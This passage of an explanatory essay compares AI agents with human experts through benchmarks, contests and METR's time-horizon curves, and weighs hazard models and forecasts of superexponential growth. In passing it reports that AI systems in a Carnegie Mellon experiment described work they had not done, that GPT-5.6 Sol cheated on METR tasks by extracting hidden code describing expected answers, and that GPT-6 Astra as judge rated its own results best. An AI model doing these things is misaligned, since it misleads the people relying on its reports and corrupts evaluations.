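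*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, provides a clearer human comparison. It took the code released with published computer science papers, removed the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and kept that part as the human reference. An AI agent then had to write a replacement that performed better than the original.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' code on 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 won 26 each, and GPT-6 Astra won 22. The agents had five hours per task and no internet access. Opus 5.5's win rate is equivalent to an Elo lead of only about 58 points.

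The researchers who wrote the original code specialized in the problem, so they are a stronger comparison than an unnamed expert. But each side had advantages. The researchers probably had far more than five hours, but they also had to come up with the idea. The agents started from a repository with a clearly marked gap, and they may have seen the paper or later work on the problem during training. The researchers also had no chance to respond to the agents' programs, as a competitor in a live contest might.

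These results make it likely that agents can often improve on experts' published code. They don't measure how often the agents would beat the same experts if both had the same goal, starting point and five-hour limit.

### What contests can and can't show

Live contests avoid several of these problems. All the contestants get the same new problem at the same time, and it is clear that the humans are trying. First prize in AtCoder's heuristic division was 1,000,000 yen, and a human who also beat the AI would have won another 600,000 yen (together, roughly $10,000). The finalists' reputations were also at stake. AtCoder is therefore better evidence about top experts than a larger benchmark with an unknown human baseline.

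Both sides can follow the same rules but have very different resources. An AI company can run many attempts at once, which a human finalist can't do, and this can affect the result. In First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. AtCoder's published scores don't show whether OpenAI's system would still have won on a budget similar to a finalist's pay.

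AI companies also choose which contests to enter. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals and stayed out of the algorithm division until its models were good enough. If companies mostly enter contests they expect to do well in, a list of famous AI victories will make AI look stronger overall than it is.

Contest problems are also as well specified as benchmark tasks, unlike much expert work. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that mathematicians also have to find interesting conjectures and useful definitions. The group considers this at least as important as proving theorems but has no concrete proposal for testing AI on it.

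An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, reported by Inc. Russia in November 2026, tested AI on less tidy problems. Specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI systems worked on them with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the AI described work it hadn't done.

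No human team attempted the same problems under the same conditions, so this wasn't a contest, and top scientists might also have failed at many of the problems. The grading is also questionable, because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and rated its own results best, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But a top scientist would rarely report experiments that never happened. A false claim of success does little harm in a programming contest, where the automatic judge rejects the program, but in research someone may need days to discover that the work was never done.

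## How does a time-horizon curve compare AI with people?

A contest between AI and people shows which did better on one set of problems, but not how the result depends on task length. AI systems tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR measures their success rates at different task lengths. The lengths are based on how long people take, and only the AI's success rates are used, so a time horizon isn't the result of a head-to-head contest.

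### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from easy ones that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, to hard ones that take many hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

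METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow people than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Kwa and colleagues used times from human attempts for 148 tasks and estimates for 21.

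An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks that have a numerical score instead of a right answer, the agent succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance, such as the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the same research problem.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results:

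P = 1/(1 + (T/H)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, T is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotting P against the logarithm of T gives a logistic curve, an S shape that falls from 100% to 0%. A computer finds the values of H and β that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one task don't dominate the result.

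The 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/β). If H is 8 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours. If β is 0.6 instead, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon is 48 minutes.

The 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not separate measurements. METR points out that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter when the agent improves at very long tasks, even if it does just as well on short tasks as before, because the best-fitting curve becomes shallower.

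Finally, METR calculates a 95% confidence interval by repeating the fit on thousands of random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

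### What the curve leaves out

The horizontal axis shows how long people take, so the curve doesn't show the agent's own speed. Suppose an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks and needs 40 minutes for each. If a new version completes the same tasks in 4 minutes each, it is ten times as fast, but its horizon is still four hours. Extra speed lengthens the horizon only if it leads to more successes, for example by letting the agent finish within METR's time limit or giving it time to check its work.

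METR's scale also doesn't measure how far a result exceeds the passing threshold. In one division of the AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as much as the best human, but a win like that would count the same as barely passing.

The people METR timed often failed too. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* reports a logistic fit to the people's attempts, and its coefficients imply a 50% horizon of roughly an hour and a half. This probably understates their ability, since METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Even so, an agent's 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks could be better or worse than a skilled person's, and the agent's curve alone doesn't show which.

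### The latest readings

The table gives the estimates METR made for four AI models before it updated its tasks in November 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| AI model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
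|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating | No reliable estimate |

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the result changes depending on whether cheating attempts count; it isn't a confidence interval. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't regard any of the values in the range as a reliable measure of what Sol can do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

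METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly completes, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

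When an agent completes many of the longest tasks, its horizon is clearly long, but the data put only a loose upper limit on it. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends 54 hours above the estimate but only 7 hours below it.

A handful of tasks can also change the result. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks whose solutions are public, and it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research problems that Opus 4.6 was especially good at. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them.

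The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR thinks that about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It has probably overestimated the tasks that look longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours 40 minutes, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

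Better performance can shorten a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, because a steep curve would almost rule them out. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The exact horizon therefore deserves little trust, though the estimate can still show that Opus 4.6 is far ahead of models with horizons of a few minutes.

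METR has since turned to other tasks. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

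The update also includes more open-ended work, and AI did worse on it. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Two models of why success falls with length

The logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a very simple explanation. For each minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It gives the formula

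P = 2^(−T/H)

Ord imagines a task as a chain of equally long steps, all of which have to succeed, so an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance on a four-hour task has a 50% × 50% = 25% chance on an eight-hour task, which is like two four-hour tasks in a row. Its chance on a two-hour task is about 71%, because 71% × 71% is about 50%.

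Hilton's explanation is that longer tasks are more likely to contain an unusually hard step. An agent might complete a hundred routine steps and then fail at one that is too hard for it. As an approximation, Hilton assumes that only the hardest step matters.

To turn this into a formula, he imagines drawing random numbers. The task draws a number for the difficulty of each of its n steps. The agent draws m numbers from the same distribution, with a larger m for a more capable agent, and succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. All m + n numbers are equally likely to be the highest of all, so the agent's chance of success is m/(m + n). If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person needs, this becomes

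P = 1/(1 + T/H)

Hilton's formula is METR's logistic curve with β fixed at 1. A constant hazard and Hilton's formula predict similar success rates on short tasks but very different ones on long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed about one time in a thousand with a constant hazard and one time in eleven with Hilton's formula.

Hilton's formula also has the same form as a Bradley–Terry or Elo contest, with the task as the agent's opponent. The odds of success are H/T, the agent's horizon divided by the task's length, so doubling the horizon is worth about 120 Elo points. For a 90% chance of success, the horizon has to be nine times as long as the task. This measures the agent's lead over the task, so comparing the agent with an expert would also require the expert's rating against the same tasks.

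Neither explanation can be exactly right, because a constant hazard omits the agent's ability to notice and fix mistakes, and Hilton's approximation omits failures on steps easier than the hardest one. Ord replied to Hilton that it would be more natural to model the agent as facing a series of challenges of varying difficulty and having to pass every one. He regarded his own model as a first approximation and expected something better to replace it.

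### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is a simple way to test a constant hazard against Hilton's formula. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks of some length would complete three in a row about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). With a constant hazard, a task three times as long is as hard as completing three in a row, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Hilton's formula predicts a ratio of exactly 4.

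The table compares these predictions with METR's published figures and with a later refit of its data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected the figures for o3 and GPT-5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refit the data, estimating β for ten leading models on METR's larger suite. The ratios in the last column follow from those estimates.

| AI model | METR's 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio | Ratio in Zhao's refit |
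|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 9.8 |

For the other six models in Zhao's refit, the ratio ranges from just under 4 for Gemini 3 Pro to 8 for GPT-5.2. The refit has problems too. It puts GPT-5.2's horizon at about 17 hours, while METR estimated about 6.

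Both predictions are too low for nearly every model, and the constant-hazard prediction is further off. But the measured ratios are probably too high. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow, which widened the gap between the two horizons for the strongest models. This affects METR's figures for the first three models in the table.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If some tasks labelled as one hour take four, agents will fail more "one-hour" tasks than they would if the labels were accurate. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's ratio to about 6. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, giving a ratio of roughly 4. So the ratio of 10 is only weak evidence against Hilton's explanation.

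Hilton tested his prediction more directly by looking at β, which should be close to 1 for every model. Across 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. These fits came from the code METR used before it corrected the mistake, so the true values are probably a little higher. For people, β was 0.56, so their success fell more gradually than the models' did as tasks got longer.

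OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check on work that METR didn't choose. It estimates success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks, both for tasks that would take people two to four hours and for tasks twice as long. Doubling the length squares the success rate if the hazard is constant, but halves the odds of success under Hilton's formula.

| Month (2026) | Success at 2–4 hours | Constant-hazard prediction for 4–8 hours | Hilton's prediction for 4–8 hours | OpenAI's estimate for 4–8 hours |
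|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 30% | 35% |

Hilton's formula does much better. The test is crude, because tasks within each group vary in length and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, but the result agrees with METR's data. If every task of a given length is equally hard, a constant hazard makes success rates fall too quickly as tasks get longer.

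### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton (2026) used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

P = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into the task, and if k is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 predicts a ratio of about 6.6 between the two horizons, which is closer to most of METR's figures.

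Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 80% horizon was unusually short for its 50% horizon, which should have meant a lower k, but Hamilton's estimate of k was about the same as for other AI models. In Zhao's refit, the 50% horizon is only 5.6 times the 80% horizon, so the wider gap may have come from METR's earlier fit and smaller set of tasks rather than from anything special about Opus 4.5.

The choice of curve matters most for work that has to succeed nearly every time. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant hazard, 7 minutes with Hilton's formula, and under 40 seconds with a Weibull curve where k is 0.6. METR's data isn't sufficient to determine which curve is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. It has fewer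 tasks than that in total.

Zhao showed in November 2026 that Ord's new conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. The problem is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and have a half-life of 1 hour, meaning that its chance of success halves with each additional hour of human work. The other half are easy and have a half-life of 16 hours. Within each group the hazard is constant. The average success rates are then:

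| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 9 hours | 0.2% | 68% | 34% |

Adding the first hour of task length cuts the overall success rate by 27%, while going from eight hours to nine cuts it by only about 4.5%. The drop in the last column shrinks because the agent already fails almost all of the hard tasks at eight hours, so there are few successes left to lose among them. It doesn't mean that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

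Zhao proved that this can happen with any of METR's logistic curves for which β is 1 or less, meaning that the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve as a mixture of tasks with rising hazards, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which mixture produced it. Ord had mentioned the danger of averaging over different tasks in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

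Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated on certain ones. If an agent succeeds half the time overall, two attempts at a task will both succeed 25% of the time when it has an even chance on every task, but 50% of the time when it always succeeds on the same half of the tasks. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

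Zhao used this consistency to estimate whether the risk rises or falls during a task. To succeed twice at a task, an agent has to get past the same dangers twice. If the risk is constant, this is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the risk rises, the equally hard task is less than twice as long. For Opus 4.6, Zhao estimated that the equally hard task is about 1.4 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9.

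In the main analysis, the interval was entirely below 2 for nine of the ten leading models, which suggests that the risk rises. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten intervals was entirely below 2. The claim that the risk rises is therefore much less secure than the proof that the curve is ambiguous.

Even if that result holds up, it has at least two possible explanations. Each mistake an agent makes could make the next more likely, or longer tasks could be harder from the start in ways that human time doesn't fully capture. METR's tasks can't separate these explanations because each has only one length. To test them, someone would need to build several versions of the same task, each stopping at a different point, and run an agent on every version many times.

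## What happens to the curve if AI overtakes the best experts?

An AI system that could do everything the best experts can do, however long it took them, would seem to have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough to make it fail. METR's measured horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. So if AI is ever going to match experts on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

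This argument has influenced forecasts of AI progress, but it depends on what "time horizon" means. Under METR's definition, an AI could beat every expert at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

### Why the horizon might become infinite

Kwa and colleagues write in their main text that AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon", and they explain why in an appendix. If AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its success rate never drops below X%, however long the tasks get. Its X% horizon is therefore infinite, so the trend would have to rise faster than an exponential and reach infinity when AGI arrives. They add that such a system would still be limited to tasks that people could also do, given enough time.

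Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, finds it hard to believe that the length of tasks AI can do would keep doubling at a steady rate. If it doubled every seven months, an AI that almost always succeeded at tasks that take professionals 10 years would need another 28 months before it could do tasks that take them 160 years. In his view, someone who can work productively on a project for ten years doesn't seem to lack anything they would need to carry on with it.

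He also gives a reason growth would speed up. If an AI can do day-long tasks but not month-long ones, it must lack some skill that matters only on longer tasks. People have a limited number of such skills, and most of them probably already matter on fairly short tasks. So if AI gains skills at a constant rate, each doubling should come sooner than the last.

Doublings that keep getting shorter can add up to infinity in a finite time. Kokotajlo suggested that each one might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 7 months, the next two take 6.3 and 5.7 months, and infinitely many take

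7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months

If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the total is 35 months. Nobody has a good way to choose between 10% and 20%, or to show that doubling times will shrink at all.

The infinite-horizon argument shows that growth has to speed up if AI is to match experts at tasks of every length. That could be true even if AI never matches them, so the argument isn't in itself a reason to expect expert-level AI sooner. If anything, someone who thought a horizon of a few years would be enough should expect to wait longer after hearing it. Kokotajlo's point about skills does give a reason to think progress will accelerate.

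An infinite horizon doesn't require a sudden jump in ability either. Suppose someone had graded chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. The grade would have risen steadily for years and then jumped to infinity once no amount of thinking was enough, even if the programs kept improving at the same pace. Human time is a useful measure of AI ability only until AI overtakes people.

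### The fixed pass mark

The AI Futures Project has itself pointed out a problem with the argument, in a passage quoted in the discussion of a post by Hilton. METR grades AI by its absolute success rate, not by whether it succeeds more often than people. People succeed less often as tasks get longer. If the same is true of an AI, its success rate will eventually fall below 50%, even if it is always higher than people's.

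An AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts the 50% horizon of the people METR timed at 98 minutes. If an AI had ten times their odds of success at every task length, it would succeed 91% of the time where they succeed half the time, and 9% of the time where they succeed 1% of the time. Based on METR's data on people, its 50% horizon would be only about 109 hours.

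*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that tasks can be long for different reasons. Some consist of many fairly easy parts, and people can complete these reliably, which is how they finish enormous projects. Others are long because they are hard, like proving a difficult theorem, and people would usually fail at these.

METR's definition makes this worse for very long tasks, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts alone. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. METR's method would count this as a seven-year task, but a good mathematician given seven years would probably not have solved it. An AI that solved half of all problems like this would be better than any human mathematician, even though its 50% horizon would be only seven years.

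A member of the AI Futures Project later suggested that faulty tasks might be the main cause. Longer tasks have more room for bugs and ambiguities, which can make them impossible for anyone to complete. His tentative best guess was that AGI would have an infinite horizon on a perfect set of tasks. A METR researcher added that METR could switch to a different curve if it found many faulty tasks.

Hilton replied that even perfect tasks wouldn't produce an infinite horizon, because that would also require perfect reliability. If an AI completes 99% of million-year tasks, it will complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, and a typical ten-million-year task is presumably harder than that. By the same reasoning, its 50% horizon would be at most about 69 million years. The AI Futures forecaster agreed that this was the main reason to doubt that horizons would become infinite, but found it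 strange that even the most intelligent AI possible would almost always fail once tasks were long enough.

The answer also depends on whether speed and cost count. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses METR's definition but requires the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as people. Under this rule, an AI that could do tasks of any length would still have a finite horizon if its costs grew faster with task length than people's did.

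A horizon of 69 million years is effectively infinite. The objection matters more for the 109-hour example, where an AI that is better than people at everything has a horizon that looks unremarkable. METR's curve could therefore keep rising at its usual pace while AI overtakes people, without showing when that happens.

### Measuring the horizon against people

One solution, proposed in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, is to replace the fixed pass mark with people's own success rate. The resulting human-relative horizon is the task length up to which an AI succeeds more often than the people METR timed. It is infinite if the AI does better at every length.

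The calculation starts from METR's logistic curves. If logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, each side's curve becomes a straight line:

logit P = a + b·log₂(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes, a is the logit on a one-minute task, and b is the change in the logit each time the task length doubles. Since the success rate falls as tasks get longer, b is negative. The logit is zero at the 50% horizon H, so a = −b·log₂(H).

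The AI and the people are equally likely to succeed where their lines cross:

a_AI + b_AI·log₂(t) = a_human + b_human·log₂(t)

Rearranging gives

log₂(t) = (a_human − a_AI)/(b_AI − b_human)

If the AI is better on short tasks but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, its human-relative horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to match people's. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for people, and its success rate dropped to match theirs at about four and a half hours. People did better on tasks longer than that because their success rate fell more gradually.

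Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of about −0.40, compared with −0.38 for people. Putting these rounded figures into the formulas gives

a_AI = 0.40 × log₂(289) ≈ 3.27

a_human = 0.38 × log₂(98) ≈ 2.51

log₂(t) ≈ (2.51 − 3.27)/(−0.40 + 0.38) = 38

The crossing is at 2³⁸ minutes, or about 275 billion, which is more than 500,000 years. The post used unrounded values and got 444 billion minutes.

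At the crossing, the fitted curves give both the AI and people about one chance in 150,000 of succeeding. Both would almost certainly fail, so neither figure means that Opus 4.5 could do a job lasting thousands of years. METR's tasks also only go up to 30 hours, so nearly all of the distance to the crossing is extrapolated.

The result is enormous because the formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which are almost the same. If the AI's slope were −0.41 instead of −0.40, the crossing would come about a thousand times sooner. If it were −0.38, the lines would be parallel and the horizon would be infinite. These differences are much too small to detect in METR's data.

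### What if people did better?

METR doubts that its figures reflect what people can really do, partly because its payments encouraged them to give up early. The post therefore repeats the calculation with a stronger, hypothetical group of people. METR's curve gives people a 22% chance on 16-hour tasks. The post raises this to 50% by making their slope shallower while keeping a_human at 2.51:

b_human = −2.51/log₂(960) ≈ −0.253

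log₂(t) ≈ (2.51 − 3.27)/(−0.40 + 0.253) ≈ 5.2

The crossing is now at about 36 minutes. Above that length, people do better. The table shows the success rates that these curves imply:

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, METR's curve | People, stronger assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

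All the numbers in the table are fairly ordinary. On 16-hour tasks, the AI is 11 percentage points ahead of people in one case and 17 points behind in the other, but its human-relative horizon falls from half a million years to 36 minutes.

Even the ranking of AI models depends on the assumption about human performance. Opus 4.5 has a far longer horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when measured against METR's curve (444 billion minutes versus 440 minutes), but a slightly shorter one when measured against the stronger group (35.9 minutes versus 39.4 minutes). Opus 4.5's success rate declined more slowly as tasks got longer, but it did a little worse on short tasks.

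The slope of −0.40 was probably wrong too. After the post came out, METR corrected the mistake that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Zhao's later refit implies a slope of about −0.56 for Opus 4.5. With that slope and the other numbers unchanged, the crossing falls from hundreds of billions of minutes to about 49 hours. (The correction might also change the human curve, so this is only a rough guide.)

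Claude Opus 4.6's human-relative horizon would become far shorter if the model did better on easy tasks. METR's corrected figures imply a slope of about −0.41 and a crossing at trillions of minutes, but the figures METR got after removing the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes imply a crossing at roughly 100 hours. A commenter on the post had suspected that Opus 4.5's long horizon was similarly due to surprising failures on short tasks.

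At a crossing, the two sides are also only equal, and the AI is far from a heavy favourite. On 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 scores 33% and people score 22%, which gives the AI an expected head-to-head score of about 0.56, or a lead of about 39 Elo points.

Comparing AI with people at each task length is still useful. It answers a question that METR's horizon leaves open, and the success rates at 4 or 16 hours are reasonable numbers to compare. The point where the two lines meet is a poor summary because the lines are nearly parallel.

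### The projected dates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used the measure to project when AI would overtake people. It first fitted an exponential curve to models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

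An exponential curve stays finite at every date, so it can't give a date when AI overtakes people on tasks of every length. For this reason, the post also fitted a hyperbolic curve. A simple example is H = c/(T − d), where d is today's date and T is a fixed future date. The horizon H grows without limit as d approaches T. This shape is natural for the human-relative horizon if AI's slope improves steadily, because the difference between the AI and human slopes in that horizon's formula shrinks to zero.

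The post compared the two curves using Akaike weights, which are higher for a curve that fits the data closely and lower for one with more adjustable numbers. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbolic curve got a weight of 0.99 and the exponential got 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, with 0.55 to 0.45. These figures exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that the results depend heavily on which models are included.

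The hyperbolic fit gave a date for each assumption about people:

| People's success rate on 16-hour tasks | Projected date for AI to be ahead at every length |
|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's curve | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

Dates given to the day look far more certain than they are. Another method in the post extrapolates the slopes alone and dates the overtaking to about 2029. But the slopes are very noisy, and time explains only about 30% of their variation.

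The first projection arguably came true early. METR's results for Opus 4.5, published when the post was mostly finished, already put AI ahead of METR's human curve at every practical task length. The later correction casts doubt on this, but Opus 4.6's corrected curve from March 2026 shows the same thing. Removing its failures on very easy tasks would still leave it ahead on tasks of up to roughly 100 hours, which is longer than any task METR used. So by early 2026, AI was probably more reliable than the people METR had timed, on the kinds of tasks they had attempted.

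This is a much weaker achievement than overtaking experts. Against the stronger group, which has a 50% chance of completing 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.6's crossing is at only about seven and a half hours. METR's published results can't show whether later models met the December date, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours and nobody has measured the stronger group. The April date has the same problem.

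The evidence for a hyperbolic curve has also weakened. When a commenter objected that the slopes showed no consistent trend, the post's author replied that the trend across companies had become statistically significant with Opus 4.5. But in Zhao's refit, Opus 4.5's curve is about as steep as GPT-5's, so the trend may have come mostly from METR's mistake.

### Has growth already become superexponential?

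A trend is superexponential if its doubling time keeps falling. If horizons used to double every seven months and now double every four, they are growing faster, but the new trend is exponential if the doubling time stays at four months.

In early data, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon across 12 leading models, while a hyperbolic curve fitted poorly. They avoided more complicated curves because 12 models are too few to support them.

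Growth then sped up. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had increased about sixfold in the nine months since that paper, which is equivalent to doubling every three and a half months. It is unclear whether growth will keep accelerating.

Hilton argues that putting more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to these measurements is unreasonable. Writing after the release of GPT-5, he accepted that growth would probably become superexponential eventually, as AI speeds up AI research, but he claimed that the existing data gave almost no evidence about when. He would extend the trend of the past year to forecast one year ahead, and the trend of the past five years to forecast five years ahead.

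His main reason is that the recent speed-up has a simple cause that should be temporary. The newest models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets rewarded for success. Companies started by using little computing power for this training, so they could increase the amount very quickly. Once it uses about as much computing power as older kinds of training, they can't keep increasing the amount at the same rate.

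Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A model that practises on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take roughly twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon.

He doubts that some set of general skills lets people do projects of any length. A ten-million-year project might be much harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone would have to combine ten extremely complicated results. He compares the skills argument to claiming that chess programs should improve faster and faster once they have learned the basic skills of the game, which hasn't happened.

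A member of the AI Futures Project agreed with most of what Hilton said about the data. The group's original forecast had put equal weight on exponential and superexponential growth, but mainly for conceptual reasons. He found it very hard to believe that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would take as much additional computing power as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. A ten-hour programming task often needs more planning and error correction than a one-hour task, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years already has the skills to continue.

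He also rejected the comparison to chess programs, which kept improving far beyond the best humans. In his view, an AI that can do million-year tasks is roughly at the level of a top human. Going from one million years to ten million would be like gaining a tiny fraction of an Elo point just below that level.

This disagreement is mostly about what very long tasks would be like, and nobody has any on which to test AI. Even a three-year horizon is hard to interpret. METR asks whether it would mean working for three years with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone, and it can't tell from its own tasks because none involves interacting with a person. Kokotajlo's point about skills is plausible for long projects made up of familiar kinds of work. It is less convincing for research problems, where another ten years might not be enough without a new idea.

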